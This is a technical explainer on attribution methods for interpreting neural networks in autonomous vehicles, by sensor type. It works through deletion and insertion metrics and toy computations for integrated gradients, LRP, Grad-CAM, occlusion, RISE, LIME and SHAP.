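# Explaining the AI in autonomous vehicles by type of sensor data: camera, LiDAR, radar, time series, audio and telematics

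## What vehicle sensors record and what an attribution is

An autonomous vehicle uses sensors and software to do some or all of its own driving. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 papers, divides the software into perception (working out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it), planning and prediction (choosing a path based on what other road users are likely to do) and control (steering, accelerating and braking along that path). Neural networks now do much of this work, and some systems use a single network for both perception and planning. Such a network has millions of learned parameters, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them why the car braked for one shadow and ignored the next. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such decisions.

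Many explanation methods take one output of the model and score every part of the input by how much it contributed to that output. The set of scores is an attribution. The sensor determines what counts as a part and what it would mean for that part to be missing.

### Six kinds of data

The model receives a camera image as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 6.2 million of these values, and neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same object. The model may be a detector, which outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence ("pedestrian, 0.90"), or a planner, which outputs the path the vehicle should take over the next few seconds. Cameras capture texture and colour well but do worse in low light, glare and bad weather, as Yeong, Panduru and Walsh point out in *Exploring the Unseen* (2025), a review of how vehicles combine their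 sensors.

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) fires laser pulses and times the echoes. This produces a point cloud, a list of perhaps 100,000 points per sweep, each with three coordinates and the intensity of the reflection. Unlike the pixels in an image, the points can be reordered without changing the scene. Points are dense near the vehicle and sparse farther away, and most of the space around the car contains none, so many models first group the points into voxels, small cubes of space. The typical output is again a box, but in three dimensions.

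Radar measures the delay of a radio echo, which gives distance, and its shift in frequency, which gives radial speed (speed towards or away from the sensor). A range-Doppler map plots energy against distance and radial speed. It looks like an image and a model can treat it as one, but neither axis shows left-right position on the road. If the vehicle is stationary, two parked cars at the same distance on opposite sides of the street appear in the same cell, while a pedestrian at that distance walking towards the sensor appears in another. A model usually turns the map into a list of objects, each with a class. Yeong and colleagues note that radar works far better than LiDAR in fog and rain but captures less fine detail.

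The vehicle also records data about itself. Its CAN bus, the internal network that links its control units, carries speed, steering angle, brake pressure and many other signals, and an inertial sensor adds accelerations. A model receives a window of these time series as a table of channels by time steps. For example, eight signals read ten times a second for five seconds make an 8-by-50 table. The order of the time steps matters a great deal, but the channels, each with its own unit, can be listed in any order. The model's output might be an alarm for a failing part or a forged message, or a forecast of the driver's next manoeuvre.

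A microphone also records a time series, often with 16,000 pressure readings a second. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, computes how much energy each window has at each frequency, and places the results side by side to form a spectrogram. The spectrogram is another grid that resembles a photograph, but moving a sound up in it changes the pitch, so a siren may no longer be a siren, whereas a pedestrian moved up in a photograph is still a pedestrian. The model usually outputs an alarm, such as "siren nearby".

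Telematics data record how and where someone drives. By the time a model receives them, they have lost most of their detail and been reduced to a table with one row per trip or driver and columns such as hard brakes per 100 km, distance driven and share of driving at night. The order of the columns has no meaning, though the columns often measure overlapping things. The model outputs a risk score.

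### One pedestrian, one attribution

Suppose a detector draws a box around a person at the kerb and reports a pedestrian with confidence 0.90. An attribution gives each pixel a number for its effect on that result. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 sources on how to evaluate explanations, define an attribution as a vector *e* with a positive or negative entry *e*ⱼ for each input feature *j*. A high value on the legs means that the legs raised the confidence, and a negative value on a lamp post that hides one arm means that the post lowered it. Colouring the photograph by these numbers produces a saliency map, or heatmap. The box around a cyclist in the same frame has a different attribution because it is a different output.

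"Raised" implies a comparison, and many methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. If the detector's confidence in a pedestrian is 0.90 on the original image and 0 on the black one, the difference to divide among the pixels is 0.90, and some methods guarantee that the scores add up to exactly that difference. A grey baseline may give different scores, although the detector has not changed. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against reading any such score as a cause, because one can often alter an "important" feature without changing the prediction.

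Attributions are one kind of explanation, and reviewers classify the kinds differently. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish visual explanations, textual explanations and feature-importance scores. Dembinsky and colleagues sort explanations by form into attributions, human-readable concepts, examples (such as the smallest change to a scene that would alter the output), surrogate models (simple models fitted to imitate a complex one and interpreted in its place) and explanations in words. Kuznietsov and colleagues sort them by their role in the driving system, under headings such as interpretable design, interpretable monitoring and interpretable validation. These categories are somewhat blurred, since interpretable design includes a network that detects sun glare, although its explanation is a heatmap from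 Grad-CAM, a method that uses the gradients of an otherwise opaque network.

A local explanation covers one input, such as one pedestrian in one frame. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance which trip features matter most to a risk score across all drivers. Kuznietsov and colleagues place cohort explanations between the two, covering a group of inputs such as all pedestrians at night. Most attributions are local, though averaging them over many inputs gives a global ranking. Atakishiyev and colleagues use "global" to mean an account of all of a car's high-level decisions from start to destination, which looks more like a long series of local explanations.

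Methods also differ in how much access they need. White-box methods use the model's gradients or activations, so whoever runs them must have the network itself. Black-box methods need only inputs and outputs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of an image thousands of times, record the model's confidence each time, and score each pixel by the average confidence over the runs in which it stayed visible. They used 4,000 random masks for one network and 8,000 for another, which is a lot of computing for one heatmap. But a carmaker that buys its perception software as a sealed unit has no other option. (Some authors, Kuznietsov and colleagues among them, also say "white box" of a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree.)

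An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model relies on, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that an attribution can be one without the other. A heatmap that highlights a pedestrian's legs looks right, but the detector may have relied on the zebra crossing while the attribution method marked the legs for their strong edges. If the heatmap highlights the zebra crossing instead, either the method has failed or the detector has learned to expect people on crossings, and nobody can tell which by looking at the heatmap. The implausible heatmap might well be the more useful one, since it could expose a detector that misses people who cross elsewhere.

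### Taking a part away

The obvious way to check faithfulness is to remove parts of the input and see how the output changes. Many attribution methods compute their scores the same way. Dembinsky and colleagues leave data format out of their classification because most evaluation measures work with any format. The formulas do, but someone still has to decide what removing part of the input means for each format.

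An engineer can remove part of a camera image by blacking out a patch, blurring it or filling it in from the surrounding pixels. They can delete a LiDAR point outright, because a point cloud has no fixed length and normally contains empty space. Removing data is harder in the other formats.

| Data | Part that gets a score | Common stand-in for "nothing there" | What the altered input may resemble |
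|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Pixel or patch | Black, grey or blur | A dark object with sharp edges |
| LiDAR point cloud | Point or voxel | No point | A surface that returns no echo, such as glass |
| Range-Doppler map | Cell or block of cells | Background noise | An empty road |
| Vehicle signals | One channel over a time window | The channel's mean, or a stretch of another drive | A different manoeuvre |
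| Spectrogram | Block of time and frequency | Silence or background hum | A muffled sound |
| Trip table | Column | The average driver's value | A real driver |

Speed shows the difficulty best, because a speed of zero means that the vehicle is standing still, not that information is missing. Setting the signal to zero for a short window during a drive at 60 km/h, with readings a tenth of a second apart, creates an apparent deceleration of about 17 times gravity. An alarm model may well react to this apparent crash, but its reaction reveals little about how it used the original speed. The channel's mean is a less extreme replacement, but it is still a speed and may still create a jump. A segment from another drive looks realistic by itself but can contradict the brake pressure recorded at the same time. Each replacement can produce a different attribution for the same model.

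### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

The deletion score measures how quickly a model's confidence falls as pixels are removed from an image, starting with those the attribution scored highest. Petsiuk and colleagues record the model's confidence on the intact image, then black out pixels in order of score, recording the confidence after each step until the whole image is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed. If the attribution has found the pixels the model relies on, confidence drops sharply early on and the area is small.

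Take the pedestrian at 0.90 and, to keep the sum short, cut the image into five equal patches. The confidences here are invented.

| Share of image removed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored patch first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Lowest-scored patch first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

If the points are joined with straight lines, the area under the curve for highest-first removal is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.26, where 0.45 is half of the starting value and the final 0 is half of the end value. The same method gives 0.61 for lowest-first removal, which is the deletion score an attribution would get if it ranked the patches in exactly the reverse of the correct order.

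Insertion starts from an empty image and puts the highest-scored pixels back first, so a larger area is better. The table's lowest-first row, read from right to left, gives the confidence with nothing present (0.00), with the best patch alone (0.30), with the best two (0.60) and so on. The insertion score is therefore also 0.61. Dembinsky and colleagues point out this equivalence, which holds only if both tests replace missing patches in the same way. Petsiuk and colleagues use black for deletion but start insertion from a blurred image. They use blur for insertion because the outline of a lone patch on a plain background can suggest an object (an oval patch may look like a balloon). They avoid it for deletion because a good classifier easily fills in small blurred regions from their surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts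 from the real image and insertion from an arbitrary one, such as all black.

With one standard image classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Because a detector outputs many boxes, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the class probability with the similarity between the original detection and the model's output on the altered image.

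Settings vary too. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) takes a region roughly nine times the size of the pedestrian and sets pixels to zero in 25 steps, stopping when half the region has been zeroed. The area under that curve is not comparable with the area under a curve that runs to the end, so the audit bases its conclusions only on relative differences between its own scores.

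The pointing game is simpler. A heatmap scores a hit if its highest-scored pixel lies inside the box that a human annotator drew around the object, and a miss otherwise. The final score is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over the classes of object. Since people draw the boxes, this mainly tests plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A heatmap that correctly points to the road would count as a miss. The score also depends on the pictures used. With the same type of network, RISE scored 87% on one collection of photographs and 51% on another.

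### Who uses the explanations

*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) draws on industry interviews and reports growing demand for perception models that others can audit. It matters who those others are, and Atakishiyev and colleagues list road users, developers, regulators together with insurers, and company executives. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) also look at how and when to deliver an explanation, which matters a good deal to a passenger but hardly at all to an engineer reading a log file.

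Engineers want to find faults that they can fix. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier reported a cow in a picture of sheep, and the heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They guessed that the training data contained few black sheep, which an engineer could test by adding more. The heatmap has to be faithful to the model for this to work, whether or not it looks sensible.

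Safety assessors have to judge an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) takes 19 criteria for that evidence from three ISO publications on road vehicles and one academic guideline, then checks which kinds of explanation could meet them in principle. SHAP scores each feature by estimating its Shapley value, which is the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding the features. It fully met four criteria and failed nine. Grad-CAM met two and failed fourteen. By this assessment, SHAP is admissible as evidence for defining safety requirements and for verifying the model, while Grad-CAM is admissible only for verification.

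Accident investigators have to separate the root cause from its symptoms and say whether the trigger was already known, but a ranking of scores doesn't show what caused what. Priyadershi and colleagues describe a case where a change in image brightness caused a 32-metre error in a planned path, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible reasons. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because the model they applied it to explained only about 12% of the variation in path error on test data, and the poor ranking may be due to that model. Their preferred alternative, a causal model with explicit arrows from cause to effect, detected only three of the seven kinds of disturbance they introduced, while SHAP put the true disturbance in its top five in 53% of a set of failures that the driving model's written reasoning had missed. The team all work for NVIDIA and did the scoring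 themselves. Still, they seem right that an attribution can show an investigator where to look first but cannot establish what caused the crash.

To price a policy, insurers want local reasons for one driver's risk score, in terms the customer can understand and dispute, and a global account of what raises and lowers the model's scores. After a collision, they want the same explanation as the investigator, because it helps determine who pays. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz has said it will take legal responsibility for accidents in which its self-driving system is engaged. In such accidents, the insurer's questions are about the software rather than the driver.

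## How the main attribution methods compute their scores

Let x be an input with features x₁ to xₙ, and let f(x) be the output to explain, such as the 0.90 the detector gives the pedestrian at the kerb. Attribution methods differ mainly in which inputs they run the model on. Some use only x, some use points on a line from the baseline to x, and others use many copies of x with parts missing. The methods can give different scores even for a model small enough to work out by hand.

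Take a single neuron with two inputs:

f(a, b) = max(0, 2a + b − 1)

Here a could be how strongly an earlier layer detects legs, and b how strongly it detects a head. The function max(0, z) is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a very common nonlinearity in image networks, and the −1 is the neuron's bias, which acts as a threshold. The input is a = b = 1 and the baseline is a = b = 0.

| a | b | 2a + b − 1 | f |
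|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The output rises by 2 between baseline and input, and a should presumably get more of the credit than b.

### Gradients and gradient times input

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the change in the output per unit change in feature i, for a very small change. Training software already computes gradients by backpropagation, which works from the output back through the layers. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every pixel. At a = b = 1 the ReLU is active and the gradient is (2, 1).

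A plain gradient ignores how much of each feature is present. At a = 0.5 and b = 2 the output is still 2 and the gradient still (2, 1), although b now supplies two units and a only one. Gradient times input corrects this:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

It gives (1, 2) at that second point and (2, 1) at a = b = 1. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the plain gradient a local attribution because it describes tiny changes around the input. They call the product a global attribution because it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. That baseline is zero, even if the user did not consciously choose it. Many image networks first subtract the average colour, so zero often means mid-grey rather than black.

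The scores (2, 1) add up to 3, but f is 2. The sums differ because gradient times input extends the slope at the input in a straight line back to an input of zero, where the line would reach −1. The real function flattens out at 0 before that point.

Scores taken directly from the gradient are more misleading when the output is flat near the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) with baseline 0 and input x = 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though it alone produced the output. This breaks an axiom they call sensitivity, which requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. A detector's output may well be flat in the same way when it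 is already almost certain of a pedestrian.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the plateau by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the neuron, the line runs through the points a = b = α. The sum 2a + b − 1 equals 3α − 1, so the neuron is off for the first third of the line, with gradient (0, 0), and on for the rest, with gradient (2, 1). The average gradients along the line are 4/3 for a and 2/3 for b, which add up to 2, the difference f(x) − f(x′). Integrated gradients scores always add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

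Software replaces the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough, so the method takes tens to hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient. Completeness helps in choosing the number of steps, because the scores should add up to the change in the model's output. With four evenly spaced points on the line, three fall where the neuron is on, and the scores come out as 1.5 and 0.75. Four steps are too few here, because the sum of 2.25 doesn't match the change in output.

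The baseline matters more than the number of steps. Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline scores exactly zero. With the usual black baseline, a pedestrian's black coat can't receive any attribution, however much the detector relies on it. With a white baseline, the coat could receive attribution, but white lane markings would score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's output is close to zero, but many images meet that condition. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) leaves the method out of its comparison, partly because in normal use there is no ground truth against which to tune such settings.

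The case for integrated gradients rests on axioms rather than tests. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. So they listed properties that any attribution should have:

- Completeness, as above.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
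- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that without the last property, the scores may carry information about the architecture. A theorem from the economics of cost-sharing shows that a method can always satisfy all four properties only if it averages gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. The straight line is the only such path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The theorem doesn't help with choosing the baseline.

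### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value, treats it as an amount of "relevance", and passes it back layer by layer until it reaches the input. Each neuron hands its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. For a neuron j with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and bias bⱼ, the epsilon rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

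The small number ε prevents division by zero. In the example, the output neuron has relevance 2. Its contributions are 2 from a, 1 from b and −1 from the bias, which total 2. So a gets 2, b gets 1 and the bias gets −1.

The rule is based on conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. In this example, the totals match only if the bias of −1 is included, but a heatmap shows only the inputs' scores of 2 and 1. Arras and colleagues note that the input scores sum exactly to the output only when all biases are zero, and that setting them to zero is a useful way to check an LRP program.

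Ancona and colleagues explained why the answer matches gradient times input. They proved that the epsilon rule is ordinary backpropagation with one change: at each nonlinearity, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. Both are 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, so the two methods give the same scores in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same result in a different way. The methods differ with a sigmoid, which outputs about 0.5 when its input is 0.01, so the ratio is about 50 while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP gave meaningless maps in networks with sigmoids, with the scores concentrated on a few features.

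Gradient times input and the epsilon rule both produce speckled heatmaps on images, so practitioners often use other rules for convolutional layers. One is the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise, and treats the bias the same way. With γ = 1, the neuron's contributions become 4, 2 and −1, which total 5. Dividing the relevance of 2 in those proportions gives 1.6 to a, 0.8 to b and −0.4 to the bias. As γ grows, the bias's share approaches 0 and the scores approach 4/3 and 2/3. These limits match the integrated gradients only because this model is so small.

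LRP needs one forward and one backward run, however many features there are. It requires deeper access to the model, because the program has to apply a suitable rule at every layer. Somebody has to choose those rules, so two engineers who both report "LRP" for the same detector may have computed different things.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) scores the cells of a late layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, one for each pattern it has learned. In some networks the last step averages each map Aₖ over all its cells (global average pooling) and adds up the averages with a weight wₖ for each class. CAM skips the averaging and keeps the grid:

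M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u, v)

Suppose a network has two 2 × 2 feature maps. The first responds to legs, with 8 and 0 in the top row and 4 and 0 in the bottom row, and has weight 1 for "pedestrian". The second responds to lamp posts, with 4 in the top right cell and 0 elsewhere, and has weight −1. The maps average 3 and 1, so the class score is 3 − 1 = 2. CAM adds the weighted maps cell by cell, which gives 8 and −4 in the top row and 4 and 0 in the bottom row. Dividing these values by the number of cells, four, gives 2, −1, 1 and 0, which add up to the class score.

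Grad-CAM removes the need for that particular last step. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score y over the map's H × W cells, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative results to zero:

αₖ = (1/HW) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(u, v)

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In the example, the average gradients are 1/4 and −1/4, and the weighted sums for the four cells are again 2, −1, 1 and 0. The final ReLU sets the −1 to 0, so the lamp post's evidence against a pedestrian disappears and the cells sum to 3. Software usually enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and rescales its values to between 0 and 1, so the map for an uncertain pedestrian detection can look as bright as the map for a confident one.

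The method needs access to the chosen layer, one forward run, and one backward run to that layer. This takes little compute, but the map is coarse. In a network that shrinks the image 32-fold in each dimension, a distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall is little more than one cell tall on the map.

Averaging the gradient also loses information. If a feature map raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its weight is zero and it drops out of the heatmap. HiResCAM instead multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell. According to Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, the cell-by-cell gradients are closer to what the network computes at that layer but can be noisy or vanish, while the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image.

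Dozens of variants exist. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers that introduce or analyse them. Ablation-CAM deletes one feature map at a time and uses the drop in the score as that map's weight. Score-CAM uses each map as a mask on the photograph and takes the resulting class score as the weight. Both avoid gradients but need a forward run for every map, which Cai says typically makes them hundreds of times slower than Grad-CAM. Finer-CAM changes the output under explanation: it uses the difference between two class scores, so a heatmap could show why the network preferred "cyclist" to "pedestrian" and omit the head and torso that support both. (ODAM, another relative, explains single detected objects.)

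### Occlusion and random masking

Occlusion needs only black-box access. It replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the drop:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = x′ᵢ)

Without a, the neuron's output falls from 2 to 0, and without b it falls from 2 to 1, so the scores are (2, 1), which sum to 3. For n features the method takes n + 1 runs, which would mean millions if each pixel were a feature. Ancona and colleagues mention methods of this type that need hours for one image. In practice people occlude square patches instead, but the patch size affects the scores. In one of the paper's examples, the map focused on the main subject only when the patches were large.

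Occlusion also fails when either of two features is enough on its own. Suppose a detector needs to see only one of a pedestrian's two legs, as in max(a, b) with a = b = 1. Masking either leg alone doesn't change the output, so both legs score zero, even though masking both would make the detector miss the pedestrian.

RISE, the random masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, deals with this by hiding many parts at once. With N random masks m, each of which leaves a pixel visible with probability p, its average for pixel i is

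Sᵢ = (1/Np) Σₘ f(x ⊙ m) mᵢ

where x ⊙ m is the masked image and mᵢ is 1 if pixel i is visible and 0 otherwise. To avoid masks that look like random dots, the program draws each one on a small grid and enlarges it with soft edges. D-RISE adapts the idea to detected objects, and OccAM to LiDAR point clouds.

With p = 1/2, the four on-off combinations of the neuron's inputs are equally likely. When a is visible, the outputs are 1 and 2, so a scores 3/2. When b is visible, they are 0 and 2, so b scores 1. These scores include an offset, because a third input with no influence would still score 0.75, the average over all four combinations. The offset is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but a RISE score of 0.75 can't be read as a contribution of 0.75. Subtracting the average output with the feature hidden removes the offset and gives 3/2 for a and 1/2 for b.

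### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses similar samples to fit a surrogate model. For an image it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into perhaps a hundred patches of similar colour (superpixels).
2. Create many copies with random patches greyed out, and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the output from which patches are present, and report its coefficients as the scores.

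The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for complexity, where z lists the patches present in a copy of the input and π(z) is that copy's weight. LIME needs only the model's outputs, but it often has to run the model a thousand times or more. The sampling is random, so repeating it can give somewhat different scores.

The weights strongly affect LIME's scores, even when the model stays the same. For this neuron, if all four combinations count equally, the best linear fit (with no penalty) has coefficients 3/2 and 1/2. If each missing feature halves the weight of a copy, they become 5/3 and 2/3. If the weight falls off very steeply, they approach 2 and 1, the occlusion scores. No linear surrogate fits this neuron perfectly; the equally weighted one predicts 1.75 for the original input, where the true output is 2. Anyone who presents LIME scores should at least report how well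 the surrogate fits.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Here the players are features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The average contribution of feature i over all orders is then

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out feature i, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

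Two features can be added in two orders. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and b then raises it from 1 to 2. If b comes first, it adds nothing, and a then adds 2. The average contributions are 3/2 for a and 1/2 for b, which sum to 2. In the example of the two legs, each leg gets 1/2.

Four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value: dummy, linearity, symmetry (features that add the same to every set score the same) and efficiency, also called completeness. Integrated gradients satisfy much the same axioms. Each method can still claim to be the only one because Shapley values use only the corners, where each feature is fully present or fully absent, while integrated gradients follow a path through the values in between. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with baseline 0. This function could represent a planner that drives at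 the lower of two permitted speeds. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each feature half, since neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, which seems fair.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for n inputs takes 2ⁿ model runs, one for each possible set of inputs. A trip table with 20 columns would take about a million runs, and an image divided into 100 patches about 10³⁰. Methods that approximate the values are usually called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

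KernelSHAP is LIME with a particular choice of weights. A set of s features out of n gets the weight

π(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input. In the example the scores must therefore sum to 2. The remaining two rows of the table call for a = 1 and b = 0, and the best compromise is 3/2 and 1/2, the Shapley values. With many features KernelSHAP fits the surrogate to a random sample of sets. It needs only outputs, but according to Cai its cost grows at least in proportion to the number of features, with a constant too large to ignore.

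TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and sums of trees, which are common for tabular data such as driving records. It uses the trees' branches directly and tracks all sets of features at once, so it gives exact results without sampling. For T trees with up to L leaves and depth D, the work grows as T × L × D². With 500 trees of depth 5 and 32 leaves each, this is about 400,000 steps for one driver.

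### What SHAP puts in place of an absent feature

So far, absent features have taken their baseline value of 0. SHAP more often replaces them with values drawn from data and averages the model's output over many draws. These values can be drawn in two ways.

The independent way takes the absent features from randomly chosen records, ignoring the features that are present. The conditional way takes them only from records that agree with the features present. In symbols, with x_S for the known features and X for a random record:

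- Independent: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

The two agree when the features are unrelated, but features in vehicle data are usually related. Suppose a and b measure the same thing, one from the wheels and the other from the satellite receiver, and always match. Both are 0 in half the records and 1 in the other half. The average output is then 1, and the output for a = b = 1 is 2, so the scores for that case have to account for the rise from 1 to 2.

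| Known features | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values (a, b) | (3/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Independent drawing reflects the formula, in which a has the larger weight, but it runs the model on a = 1 with b = 0, a combination that never occurs. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that such combinations can be very different from the training data and may distort the scores. Conditional drawing avoids impossible inputs, but its scores depend on what a feature indicates about the others as well as on how the model uses it. If the model were 2a and ignored b, conditional drawing would still give b half the credit.

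Independent drawing seems the better default for finding faults in a model, because a feature that the model never reads always scores zero. Conditional drawing is suited to measuring how informative a reading was about the output, but it is harder because it requires modelling how the features depend on each other. KernelSHAP programs normally draw independently from a background sample. One variant of TreeSHAP does the same. Another follows both branches when a feature is missing and weights them by how many training records went each way, which roughly approximates conditional drawing. The label "SHAP" alone therefore doesn't identify which kind of drawing was used.

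### Why the answers differ

The following table returns to the zero baseline. Grad-CAM is missing because the neuron has no grid of cells.

| Method | Scores (a, b) | Sum | Access | Model runs for n features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2, 1 | 3 | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3, 2/3 | 2 | Gradients | 20 to 300 of each |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 2, 1 | 3 (2 with the bias) | Every layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |
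| LRP, gamma rule, γ = 1 | 1.6, 0.8 | 2.4 (2 with the bias) | Every layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | 2, 1 | 3 | Outputs | n + 1 |
| RISE, p = 1/2 | 3/2, 1 | 2.5 | Outputs | Thousands |
| LIME, equal weights | 3/2, 1/2 | 2 | Outputs | Often a thousand or more |
| Shapley values | 3/2, 1/2 | 2 | Outputs | 2ⁿ, or thousands with sampling |

Feature a alone adds 1 to the output and b alone adds 0, but together they add 2. The extra unit depends on both features, and the methods allocate it differently. Occlusion counts it twice, once for each feature, because removing either one eliminates it. Shapley values split it equally. Integrated gradients don't use the outputs for a or b alone, and divide the total in the ratio of the slopes, 2 to 1. LRP and gradient times input score each feature as if there were no threshold, and LRP then assigns the threshold's effect to the bias.

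Only integrated gradients and Shapley values guarantee that the feature scores sum to the change in the output. LIME's scores sum to 2 by coincidence, and with the halved weights they sum to 7/3. A correct sum is useful for dividing up a risk score, but it doesn't make an attribution faithful, since scores of 0 and 2 would also sum to 2. For someone who wants to know what the detector would have done without the legs, the right score is occlusion's 2, not 3/2 or 4/3.

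### From convolutional networks to transformers

LRP and CAM grew up with convolutional networks, while many newer perception models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, attention mixes the tokens:

O = AV, where A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three versions of the tokens, and d is their length. The softmax turns each row of similarities into positive weights A that sum to 1, and each new token is a weighted average of the values. The epsilon rule covers only sums with fixed weights, so it does not apply to the product of A and V, which are both computed from the image.

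Researchers have found two ways around this. CP-LRP (2022) treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. AttnLRP (2024) splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, then passes the half assigned to the attention weights A back through the softmax to the queries and keys. For a single product with a zero baseline, the equal split matches the Shapley value.

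AttnLRP's scores stop matching Shapley values and integrated gradients when products are chained. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, AttnLRP gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the pair, then splits the pair's share equally, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network first multiplies x₂ by x₃, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The scores differ even though the function is the same, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. In both cases, occlusion gives 24 to each input, while Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give 8 to each.

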